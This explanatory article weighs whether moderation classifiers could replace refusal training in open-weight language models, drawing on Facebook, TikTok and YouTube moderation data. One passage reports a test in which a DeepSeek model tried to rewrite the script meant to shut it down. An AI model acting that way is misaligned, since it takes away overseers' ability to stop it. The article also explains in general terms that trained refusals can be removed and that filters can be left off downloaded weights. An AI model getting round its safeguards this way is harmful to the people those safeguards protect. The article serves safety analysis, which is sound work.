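# Can separately run moderation classifiers replace refusal training in open-weight models? The evidence from online platforms

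## What are moderation classifiers, refusal training and open-weight models?

Content moderation means finding material that breaks a service's rules and acting on it. Large online platforms do much of this with moderation classifiers, which are programs that score content against a rule and, if the score is high enough, trigger an action such as blocking the content, removing it or sending it to a human reviewer. A classifier runs separately from whatever produces the content. For example, a program that looks for threats in comments has no part in writing the comments.

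Companies that offer language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run the same kind of program alongside their models. They can also train the model itself to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training and has no counterpart on a social network. It is hardest to determine whether a classifier would be enough on its own for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, because the company that trained such a model often has no part in running it.

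### One request, three arrangements

Suppose someone asks a language model for working instructions for a pipe bomb.

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn a prompt into a reply, one fragment of text at a time. In refusal training, which can be a model's only safeguard, the developer runs the model on many harmful requests, scores the replies, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to decline. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training two open-weight models with a version of this method called deliberative alignment, in which the model learns the text of the safety policies and reasons about them before it answers.

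When a model with refusal training is asked how to make a pipe bomb, the model itself produces the refusal, and no other program checks the request or the reply. It generates the refusal the same way it would generate a bread recipe, so the safeguard has no separate file or off switch. Safeguards of this kind "cannot be easily separated" from the model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Removing the refusals requires changing the weights again, which someone who has the weights file can do with further training.

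Suppose a model never had refusal training but has a guard model on its input and another on its output. A guard model is a moderation classifier, usually a language model itself, that checks another model's prompts or outputs. Meta made one, Llama Guard 4, by cutting down a general-purpose model, Llama 4 Scout, and training the smaller model to classify. According to NVIDIA's page for it, Llama Guard 4 can check inputs, outputs or both. When the pipe-bomb request arrives, the input filter flags it, and a few lines of ordinary code send the user a stock message instead of passing the request to the main model. If the user had presented the request as research for a novel, the input filter might have missed it. The main model, which was never trained to refuse, would then have written the instructions, and the output filter would have checked them before the user saw them.

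This safeguard consists of a second model, a threshold, and the code that connects them to the main model. Whoever controls that code controls the safeguard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces a guard model with downloadable weights, says that product builders decide how, "if at all", to use the verdicts. A company keeps this control when it runs the main model on its own service, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter off.

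One advantage of a separate safeguard is that it can be changed without changing the main model. OpenAI explains that older classifiers learn a rule from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rule means training the classifier again. Its newer guard model takes the written policy as an input alongside the content, so editing the policy changes the rule. However, this kind of reasoning check used as much as 16% of all the computing in some of OpenAI's launches. The company also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the newer model.

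The remaining option is to use both safeguards, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as increasingly doing this. The pipe-bomb request then has to get past an input filter, a trained refusal and an output filter. Someone who switches off the filters or trains away the refusals still has to get past the other safeguard.

Combining a filter with a refusal-trained model helps more when the two fail on different requests. If each lets through one harmful request in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. If the same disguise works on both, the figure stays near one in ten. The combination can also block more harmless requests. If each layer wrongly blocks 2% of them, the two together can block almost 4%.

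### Who runs the model

The developer is the organisation that trains and releases a model. The operator is whoever runs a model or platform, and so decides whether a filter is on. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT. A hosted model is one that users can reach only through an operator's service. They send text and get text back, while the weights and the filter stay on the operator's machines.

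An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are available for download. Google releases its Gemma 4 family this way, for people to tune and deploy in their own projects. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", because developers who publish weights usually keep back the training code and data. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models with public weights, data and code. For safeguards, the most important boundary on that scale is between using a model on somebody else's servers and having a copy. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so an operator may be a firm with a data centre or one person with a laptop, who is then also the user.

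Developers who publish a model's weights also can't withdraw access or moderate how people use the model, as the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications advisory agency, observed in 2024. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on this point. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering and that the updated model encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI can't do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

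The same weights can be run by their developer and by other companies. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers its models through its own website and API and also publishes the weights. Another company can download those weights and sell access to them, which makes that company the operator. Under a policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, the hosted service and the download need separate approvals. Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that this is because the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights, and that the company therefore tests any model it plans to release openly with the guardrails removed.

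The difference can be large. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported on a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. This was one behaviour in one evaluation, and no user was asking for anything harmful, so it is weak evidence about requests such as how to make a pipe bomb. But it shows that a safety figure for a hosted model need not hold for the same model once it is downloaded.

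Some developers treat hosted access as a stage before release. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes starting with monitored hosted access and widening access only as evidence supports it. It also proposes testing how the model behaves without guardrails before release.

### Three kinds of operator

What becomes of a filter on downloaded weights depends heavily on what the operator wants, and it helps to separate three cases.

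Some operators want a filter whether or not anyone requires one. For example, a firm that builds a homework helper on Gemma 4 has to answer to parents. OpenAI is addressing operators like this when it warns that some developers and businesses will have to add safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* goes a little further and advises developers to deploy Llama Guard and related tools alongside the model. Meta's demonstration code includes these tools by default. The pupils who use the homework helper may dislike the filter, but they have no access to the code that runs it.

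Other operators have no objection to a filter and mean no harm, but have little reason to install one. Someone who wants a model to summarise emails on a laptop, for example, would have to download a separate guard model that takes up memory and slows each reply. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models. The same lack of incentive makes users less likely to add safeguards that did not come with the model, so defaults matter a great deal for this kind of operator.

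Other operators want to remove the filter. They include the person who wants the pipe bomb and a fraudster who needs a thousand convincing emails, but also novelists and security researchers who are tired of refusals and mean no harm. A safeguard's effect on this group depends on how much work it takes to defeat, since they are willing to do at least some.

The UK AI Security Institute thinks filters are worth releasing alongside open weights, even though users can disable them. It says they guard against accidental harm and misuse by unsophisticated people, and that companies can build them into their products, as the homework firm could. The protection against accidents is less certain, because the email summariser would have it only if the filter were on by default.

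### Counting a classifier's mistakes

A classifier can flag a post that breaks no rule or miss one that does, and a single "accuracy" figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. The invented counts below are for 10,000 posts on a small platform, where 100 of the posts break a rule and each post has one view.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule-breaking posts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
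| Harmless posts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the share it doesn't flag, here 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. More than two-thirds of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the classifier catches 90% of rule-breaking items and flags only 2% of harmless ones.

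This happens because harmless posts are so numerous. If 1,000 of the 10,000 posts had broken the rule, the same classifier would have flagged 900 of them and 180 harmless ones, and its precision would have been 83%. In general, precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and *p* is the share of incoming items that break the rule. A classifier's precision in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its precision in another where harmful material is rarer.

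Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that went to rule-breaking content. With no classifier running, it is 100 views in 10,000, or 1%. If the platform removes every flagged post before anyone sees it, 10 of the remaining 9,712 views are of rule-breaking posts, and prevalence falls to about 0.1%. Posts that nobody saw don't count. Low prevalence may reflect good moderation or a shortage of rule-breaking posts to begin with.

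The operator can also partly choose which kinds of mistakes a classifier makes. Most classifiers produce a score, and lowering the threshold for action raises both recall and the false-positive rate. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI reduces this trade-off by running two classifiers in sequence. A small, fast one with high recall flags anything that might matter, and a slower reasoning model reviews the flagged content.

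### What "replace" would have to mean

If a developer keeps refusal training, adding a filter is useful if it catches some of what the refusals miss. To replace refusal training, a filter has to pass three tests. Each test compares the filter with refusal training as it actually performs, taking into account that people can undo that training.

The first test is whether the filter stops as much harm as refusal training does. Both can be measured by recall, the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks or the model declines. They can be tested on the same set of requests, which should include disguised ones, since people who want a harmful answer will rephrase.

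The second is that the filter blocks no more harmless use than refusal training does. A nurse who asks about lethal doses loses as much from a blocked reply as from a refusal. The false-positive rate is the right measure because precision would change with the mix of requests even if the safeguard stayed the same. It needs to be measured at the same threshold as recall, because a filter can reach perfect recall by blocking everything.

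The third test is whether the filter stays in place for the same people as refusal training does. This question doesn't arise on a hosted service, because the operator keeps both safeguards running for everyone. With downloaded weights, we have to apply the test separately to the firm that wants a filter, the hobbyist who doesn't bother with one, and the person who wants to remove it.

The first and third tests interact, as some invented figures show. If a filter catches 95% of harmful requests when it is running, but runs for only half of them, it stops 47.5% overall. Refusal training that catches 80% when intact, and is still intact for three-quarters of harmful requests, stops 60%. If the filter ran for 70% of harmful requests instead of half, it would stop 66.5%, more than the refusal training. With real figures too, a recall score measured with the filter switched on has to be multiplied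 by the share of harmful requests for which the filter is running.

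## How do large platforms combine classifiers with human review?

On large platforms, a classifier settles many cases by itself and passes others to human reviewers, whose decisions later become its training data. The results therefore depend on the reviewers as well as the classifier, and someone who runs a classifier alongside a downloaded language model may have no reviewers.

Facebook's process is fairly easy to follow because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of 2025, when Facebook had about 264 million monthly users in the EU.

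### The route a post takes

Suppose someone writes "you're dead tomorrow" under another user's photo. It could be a threat, or a joke between friends who are playing tennis the next day. Meta has three kinds of automated check that might apply. This section starts with the crudest, but the checks need not run in this order.

A rate limit caps how quickly an account can post or take other actions. An account that leaves the same comment under 500 photos in a minute is almost certainly a bot, and a rate limit can stop it without analyzing the words.

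Matching technology compares new content with content that Meta has already found to break its rules. For files, the usual method is hash matching, in which a program computes a short digital fingerprint of each upload and checks it against a list of fingerprints of known prohibited files. Some fingerprints change very little when a user crops or compresses an image, so near-copies match too. Meta usually removes anything that matches. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) reports that platforms identify terrorist and copyrighted material mostly in this way, while hateful posts may need a mix of automation and human review. Matching doesn't help with the tennis comment, because many harmless comments use the same words.

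The classifier can assess content that nobody has seen before. It estimates how likely the comment is to break a rule, and the system then takes no action, removes the comment, escalates it to a human reviewer, or demotes it, which means showing it to fewer people. Facebook rarely uses demotion for threats, even though it seems like a natural compromise for doubtful cases. In the EU it demoted about 5,600 items for violence and incitement in those six months and removed about 683,000.

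If the system escalates the comment, it joins a queue of items that the software has flagged or users have reported. Meta ranks the queue by how severe the harm could be, how widely the content is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A post that suggests someone is about to attempt suicide goes near the top even if few people have seen it, and so does a milder post that is spreading fast.

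Low-priority items may never reach a person. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) described how Meta leaves some reported posts without human review, depending partly on how serious the threat is and how many people are likely to see it. The advocacy group GLAAD called the practice "gravely concerning". However, Meta's staff review every formal notice of illegal content under the EU law, and in the first half of 2025 the median time to act on one was 9.2 hours.

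A reviewer who opens the tennis comment has to understand its language and something of its setting. Nudity is easier to assign, and about 4,600 of Meta's reviewers worldwide handle material that doesn't require knowledge of a particular language. For other material, language coverage is uneven. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a comparison of eight platforms by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that none had moderators for all 24 official EU languages. Facebook and Instagram together had 2,961 moderators who spoke Spanish and one who spoke Maltese.

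If the reviewer removes the comment, its author can ask for another review, as can the person who reported it if the reviewer leaves it up. Some cases can then go to the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, or to an outside dispute service. Facebook users in the EU filed about 2.25 million appeals against removals of ordinary posts in the half-year.

The reviewer also records which rule the comment broke. Meta uses these labels to train its classifiers and to extend the lists that its matching technology relies on. Once a reviewer removes a new terrorist video, later copies can be removed automatically. Meta audits random samples of decisions by both reviewers and software, which provides some check on the labels.

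People also check a classifier's decisions before it is allowed to act. Meta first runs a new classifier on current posts in a log-only mode, which records what the classifier would have done but takes no action. Reviewers then check those decisions. Training data can't provide this check because it's older and may contain a different mix of posts, and a classifier's precision depends on that mix.

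After launch, Meta tracks how often the classifier acts, how often users appeal and how often those appeals succeed. If the numbers look odd, engineers may send a sample of recent decisions to human labellers or retire the classifier. These checks require live traffic, so a developer that publishes a guard model for download can run them on its own service but can't see what happens on other people's machines.

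### When a human review is worth its cost

Human review is slow and expensive, so a platform needs a rule for when to escalate. The basic rule is to send an item to a person when the expected harm from a machine error outweighs the cost of the review.

We can return to the tennis comment with invented figures. A human review costs $0.50. Removing a harmless comment costs $2, which covers the user's annoyance and a possible appeal. Leaving a real threat up costs $20. We also assume that the classifier's scores are well calibrated, so that, for example, 60% of comments with a score of 0.6 are real threats.

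| Score | Expected cost of removing | Expected cost of leaving up | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.01 | $1.98 | $0.20 | $0.50 | Leave up |
| 0.60 | $0.80 | $12.00 | $0.50 | Review |
| 0.90 | $0.20 | $18.00 | $0.50 | Remove |

At a score of 0.6, removal has a 40% chance of wasting $2, an expected cost of $0.80. Review is cheaper, so the comment goes to a person. With these costs, review is the best choice for any score between 0.025 and 0.75. If the comment were spreading and a missed threat would cost $200, the lower limit would drop to 0.0025, and many more comments would be worth reviewing.

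Spam can be different because a human review may cost more than any mistake it prevents. If missing a spam post costs $0.20, wrongly removing a harmless one costs $0.40, and a review costs $0.50, the classifier should decide every case, even the uncertain ones.

The example assumes that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they misjudge one comment in ten. At a score of 0.6, the threats they miss add $1.20 to the expected cost of a review, and the jokes they remove add $0.08. The review now costs $1.78 in total, so automatic removal at $0.80 is the better choice. Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how much more accurate reviewers are than the classifier on the cases they receive.

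Human review also works only when the decision can wait. A platform can leave a comment up or hide it for the hours that a review takes. A chatbot user expects a reply within seconds, so the operator has to allow or block it automatically, and a person can review the exchange only afterwards. Someone running a model on a laptop has no review team. In both situations, a reply with a borderline score such as 0.6 is allowed or blocked automatically, so the classifier has to be accurate enough to handle these cases without human review.

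Platforms can add another automated layer before human review. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys how companies and researchers use language models in moderation. Running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so small, fast models typically check everything and the large one handles ambiguous cases such as sarcasm. OpenAI's pair of classifiers for biology and self-harm works similarly.

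The cost rule also requires a reliable estimate of when the machine is wrong, and a language model's own confidence is a poor estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second, much simpler model could learn to make a better one. Most of the researchers work at Zefr, a moderation vendor.

In their set-up, a language model classifies whether an item breaks a rule. Its answer can be yes, no or one of two kinds of inconclusive: there is too little evidence, or the rule doesn't cover the case. The simpler model estimates the chance that this answer is right, using the probabilities behind it, the language model's reported confidence and whether the answer was inconclusive. If the chance is too low, the item goes to a person. The two kinds of inconclusive case can go to different people, since a senior reviewer can settle a hard case but a gap in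 the rules needs someone to rewrite them.

The first test used 1,680 English texts covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. GPT-4o mini, acting as the moderator, made roughly 900 judgments in the test set, and 150 were wrong. The best simple method escalated a judgment to a person whenever the model's two most likely answers were close in probability. It escalated 331 judgments, while the learned method escalated 148. Bachar and colleagues put the cost at $132 for the simple method and $38 for the learned one, compared with $127 for never escalating.

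Those dollar figures exaggerate the saving. The study's formula adds the cost of every error that gets through and also subtracts the cost of every error that a reviewer catches, so each catch counts twice. The published costs imply that about 100 of the 148 escalated judgments were wrong. If we count each error once, the learned method costs a little over $120, which is barely cheaper than never escalating. The saving is small because the study priced a review at 64% of the cost of an error, so escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated items are errors, and about 68% were.

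The saving in reviewers' time is more convincing. By the same calculation, the simple method caught almost the same number of errors, about 103, but used more than twice as many reviews.

Results were mixed in a second test, on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The learned method again roughly matched or beat the simple ones for most models, but for two of the nine it scored worse than never escalating, even by the study's own formula. The study also treats every human review as correct. The learned method needed labelled examples, about 3,500 for the text test, so people had to check a lot of the machine's work before the system could learn when to escalate.

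### How much of the work is automated

Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts and comments in the EU in the first half of 2025. Meta counts 19.3 million of those removals (81%) as automated, though the share varies widely by rule.

| Rule | Removals (millions) | Automated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spam | 10.94 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 | 94% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.58 | 91% |
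| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 0.38 | 77% |
| Restricted goods and services | 1.61 | 71% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 0.51 | 71% |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 0.15 | 68% |
| Fraud and deception | 0.59 | 54% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.68 | 11% |
| All removals, including other rules | 23.80 | 81% |

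Spam makes up almost half of all removals, and without it the automated share drops to 66%. Bullying and violence together account for only 9% of removals, but for 40% of the removals that Meta doesn't count as automated.

The likely reason is context. A nude photo is usually recognisable on its own, and spam tends to repeat itself. Whether a comment is an insult or a threat depends on who is speaking to whom, as with the tennis comment. A filter for a language model would face both kinds of problem. A request for sexually explicit text is fairly easy to recognise, but a request for a message to an ex-partner may be meant to harass them or to arrange childcare.

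These shares don't show how much harmful content the classifiers catch. A rule can have a low automated share because its classifier misses many posts that users then report, or because Meta has set a high threshold for automatic removal. Posts that neither software nor users flagged aren't in the table.

Facebook acts against accounts on a larger scale. It terminated 108.7 million in the EU during the same six months, 97% of them automatically. For listings on its Marketplace, where people sell things to each other, the automated share was only 52%. Software made almost all removals of event tickets but just 9% of removals of services.

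TikTok relies on automation even more heavily. Social Media Today (2026) reports that the platform removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, up from 93.8% in the second half of 2025. The remaining 5.9%, about six million removals, involved human review.

TikTok has cut its moderation staff in the EU. It had 6,354 moderators there in the first half of 2024, slightly more than at the end of 2023, according to *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024). Two years later it had 3,738, which was 41% fewer, though 64 more than in the previous half-year. The number of Danish-speaking moderators fell from 27 in 2023 to 11 by the end of 2025. These figures show that TikTok can operate with far fewer moderators, but not whether its decisions got worse.

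Ranking the platforms by these percentages would be a mistake. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati calculated that TikTok takes about 293,000 moderation actions a month per million EU users and YouTube about 10,000. Most of YouTube's actions are removals, while TikTok more often limits who can see content. Facebook files 70% of its decisions under "other", so it's hard to tell which rules it was enforcing.

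Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million moderation decisions that eight large platforms reported to an EU database over four months in 2023 and 2024, and found that the vast majority were automated. Human decisions took longer and more often applied only in particular countries, which may mean that platforms use people where national laws differ. However, the database relies on what companies submit, and earlier researchers found that X had described all of its decisions there as manual while acknowledging elsewhere that it used automated tools.

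### The 2020 reduction in human review

The pandemic provided a rough test of how much difference human reviewers make if they handle only a small share of removals. In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent most of their reviewers home, where many couldn't do their usual work, and both companies relied more on software.

YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review. Its transparency reports show about 11.4 million removals from April to June 2020, up from about 6.1 million in the previous quarter. Appeals rose roughly in line with removals, from about 166,000 to about 325,000, but the share that succeeded doubled from about a quarter to about half. Reversals rose from about 0.7% to about 1.4% of all removals.

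YouTube partly chose this outcome. It said at the time that it would accept more wrongful removals to avoid leaving harmful videos up, particularly in areas such as child safety and violent extremism. It also withheld the usual penalties for most videos that no person had reviewed. In terms of the cost rule, YouTube had lost the option of review and often chose removal for doubtful cases.

For some kinds of content, Facebook's figures fell instead. According to its enforcement report for the same quarter, the company acted on about 0.9 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content on Facebook, down from about 1.7 million. On Instagram the number fell from about 1.3 million to about 275,000. Facebook explained that it relied heavily on people to review this material and that their decisions also fed the technology that finds copies, so the matching lists got worse too when the reviewers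 stopped.

By contrast, Facebook acted on more hate speech, 22.5 million pieces, up from 9.6 million, after extending its automated detection to more languages. The number of appeals fell because the company couldn't always offer them, so its appeal figures for the period are of little use.

The loss of reviewers led to more wrongful removals on YouTube and probably to more missed content about self-harm on Facebook and Instagram. This was far from a controlled experiment, because people spent more time online and posted different things during lockdown, and the companies changed their software at the same time. The classifiers were also much weaker than today's, so it remains unclear whether better classifiers could do what the reviewers did.

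### Meta's language-model reviewers

Meta is now trying to find out whether automated systems can replace human reviewers. When it lost reviewers in 2020, it had to rely on its existing classifiers. In 2026 it has been giving reviewers' work to large language models, which can take some account of context.

Meta's plan to shift some review work from people to AI appeared in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which reported that, in a test, language models outperformed both existing automation and human reviewers at spotting fake celebrity accounts. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would bring more advanced AI systems to all its apps over the next few years. RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors* quotes the company as saying these systems would take over work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content" and cases involving drug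 sales and scams, where offenders keep changing tactics. People would still review some content.

In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Xiao Yu (2026), in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, attributes the account to four people familiar with the matter and dates the change to 2026, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. For some types of content, Meta aimed to hand over more than 90% of requests to the models by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources expected this to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and says it aims to improve quality.

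Outside contractors lost work first. Meta's moderators for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to roughly 5,900 in August, according to Drecksler (2026).

Meta's main evidence is two averages from its own tests, in which the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both figures are relative, so if reviewers made 100 mistakes on a set of posts, the systems would make 87 on average. Meta hasn't said how often the reviewers were wrong.

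If the averages are right, they weaken the case for routine human review, because a reviewer who costs more than a model and makes more mistakes isn't worth consulting on a typical post. But the cost rule sends reviewers the unusual posts, and a model could make fewer mistakes than reviewers on thousands of simple scams but more on threats in Maltese. To decide which posts should still go to a person, Meta would need error rates for each rule and language, which the published averages don't provide.

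According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta employees told the Financial Times that the models were blocking or hiding harmless content, that the shift from human reviewers to AI was happening too fast, and that the company lacked good enough measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

More complaints came in November, when Meta employees spoke to the Guardian. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that they described "skeleton teams" and tools that struggled with nuance, especially outside English. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that one employee said it had become much harder to reach somebody who could fix a mistake, even for people with a contact at the company. Meta responded that its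 rules are the same for everyone and that users can appeal.

The Guardian also reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise fits the employees' account, but it's weak evidence because the count depends on people contacting the group and doesn't show which takedowns were mistakes or whether a language model made them.

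Meta's averages and the employees' complaints can both be accurate, because staff hear about the mistakes that cause trouble, and those are more likely to involve politics, satire or a language few of them speak. Meta also has reasons to publish its most favourable results, and employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs have reasons to be critical.

Shortly after the March announcement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the approach could improve moderation in less widely spoken languages and reduce wrongful removals. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm and coded language and may not keep up with a sudden crisis, and they asked Meta to publish its test results.

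Replacing many reviewers with one model also changes how mistakes spread. Reviewers have different blind spots, so one may catch what another misses, but a fault in a shared program affects every post it handles. In a small example from late 2025, a bug in Meta's existing systems briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

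Meta's language-model reviewers also depend on human reviewers for training. They learned partly from human decisions on appeals, according to heise online. Xiao Yu reports that appeals still usually go to human reviewers, so Meta has a source of new human labels, though a narrower one than before.

Labels written by other models are cheaper than human labels, but they can carry a consistent bias. Kath and colleagues describe research in which chat models such as GPT-3.5 labelled too many messages as abusive, while some other models labelled too few, and each erred in the same direction across several datasets. A classifier trained on such labels would probably learn the same bias, and it would take people to notice it.

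## How often are platform classifiers wrong?

Published error rates for platform moderation range from under 0.1% to over 99%. Much of that spread comes from the use of different denominators. For example, Meta's wrongful removals are about 9% of what it removes from Facebook but less than 0.1% of what people post. Missed violations are harder to count than wrongful removals because a platform can find them only by checking content it left up.

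### Wrongful removals

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake. Instagram's precision has risen from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025. These figures cover all of Meta's removals worldwide, including those decided by people, so they don't measure the classifiers alone.

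Meta also reported its mistakes for the third quarter of 2025 as a share of everything posted. It removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content on the two platforms, and less than 0.1% of all content was removed by mistake. Since nearly all content is harmless, the second figure is close to a false-positive rate, which is the measure we need for a comparison with refusal training. Even so, 0.1% of 200 billion posts would be 200 million posts wrongly removed in three months.

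Averages like these can hide higher error rates for some kinds of content. If half of a platform's removals are for spam and 99% of those are correct, the other half could be only 83% correct and the overall precision would still be 91%. These averages also count wrongly deleting a news report the same as wrongly deleting a joke.

TikTok's figure looks better, with 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. Six months earlier, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an "accuracy rate" of 99.2%. The earlier report covered 27.8 million removals and the later one about 112 million, so TikTok had almost certainly changed what it was counting, and the drop probably doesn't mean that the software got worse.

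The gap between TikTok's 97.6% and Meta's 91% doesn't show that TikTok's classifiers are better, because TikTok's figure excludes human decisions and countries outside the EU. The gap nearly disappears when the figures are more comparable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the precision figures that eight platforms reported to the EU for their automated systems in the same half-year. Facebook reported 96% and Instagram 97%.

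### Why Meta reports both 4.1% and 24.7%

To measure precision, someone has to judge whether each removal was right. An overturn rate is easier to produce, because the platform only has to count the decisions it later reversed. In its EU report for the first half of 2025, Meta gives an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. This is the share of items its software acted on in those six months that Meta had restored by the end of July.

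The same report gives the rate by language for ordinary Facebook posts, ranging from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. The rates for all 24 languages are above the overall figure of 4.1%, so that figure can't be an average of them.

The most likely explanation is that the overall figure includes accounts. Meta calls it a percentage of "entities", a word it also uses for restored accounts in its appeals data. In those six months, Facebook's software closed 105.4 million accounts in the EU and removed 19.3 million ordinary posts and comments. Most closed accounts are probably fakes whose creators open another rather than complain. After complaints, Facebook restored about 862,000 accounts, or 0.8% of all closures. If Meta overturned 15% of the automated post removals and 0.8% of the automated account closures, the combined rate would be 3%.

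Facebook restored about 786,000 posts after appeals, or 3.3% of all the posts it removed. That rate is puzzling because it is lower than the rate for any single language. Meta may have restored other posts without an appeal, and the breakdown by language may leave out posts with no recognisable language, including a lot of spam.

The differences between languages are also hard to interpret. They don't clearly show that the software makes more mistakes where few people check it. Maltese, which had only one moderator in late 2025, has the highest overturn rate, but Estonian, with three, had a rate of 6.4%, and Spanish, with almost 3,000, had a rate of 20.6%. The rate was 10.7% for English and 23.1% for Italian. Meta's classifiers are probably not three times as reliable in Estonian as in Spanish. A low rate can also mean that fewer people appealed, or that no one available could recognise the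 mistake. Meta cautions that some restored posts did break the rules and that some mistakes are never reversed.

### Who appeals

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), over two years users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions about their posts and accounts through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

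The 30% figure may not hold for all moderation decisions, because people choose whether to appeal. Someone whose holiday photo was removed as "nudity" has good reason to appeal, while a spammer who has posted the same link 10,000 times has little. The table, calculated from Meta's figures for ordinary Facebook posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, shows how much this matters. The percentages are approximate because some appeals concern posts removed before January.

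| Rule | Removals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Removals reversed on appeal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | 3% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 24% | 54% | 12.8% |
| Spam | 4% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| All removals, including other rules | 9% | 35% | 3.3% |

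Facebook reversed 2.5% of its removals for cybersecurity and the same share of its removals for hateful conduct. Few people appealed the cybersecurity removals, and 94% of those appeals succeeded. Many people appealed the hateful conduct removals, but Meta usually judged the posts hateful again, so only 12% of those appeals succeeded.

The share of all removals that a platform reverses is therefore closer to an error rate, but it is probably too low because it leaves out wrongful removals that users didn't bother to appeal or didn't know they could appeal. The two rates also differ widely on TikTok. According to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 46% of complaints to TikTok in the EU succeeded at least partly in the second half of 2025. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* states that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in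 the last quarter of that year and reinstated 8.4 million, which is 4.8% of removals.

Success rates also depend on how a platform handles complaints. The Danish researchers found that 69% of complaints to LinkedIn succeeded, compared with 6% of those to X. Three-quarters of the complaints to X never got a decision, so its lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean its moderation is better. Instagram settled the typical complaint in about 12 minutes, but didn't report whether a person or a program decided it.

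### What prevalence can show about misses

Users may complain when their posts are removed, but platforms often have no record of the violations a classifier misses. The figure Meta publishes most regularly on these misses is prevalence, which it estimates from a sample of views that reviewers have labelled.

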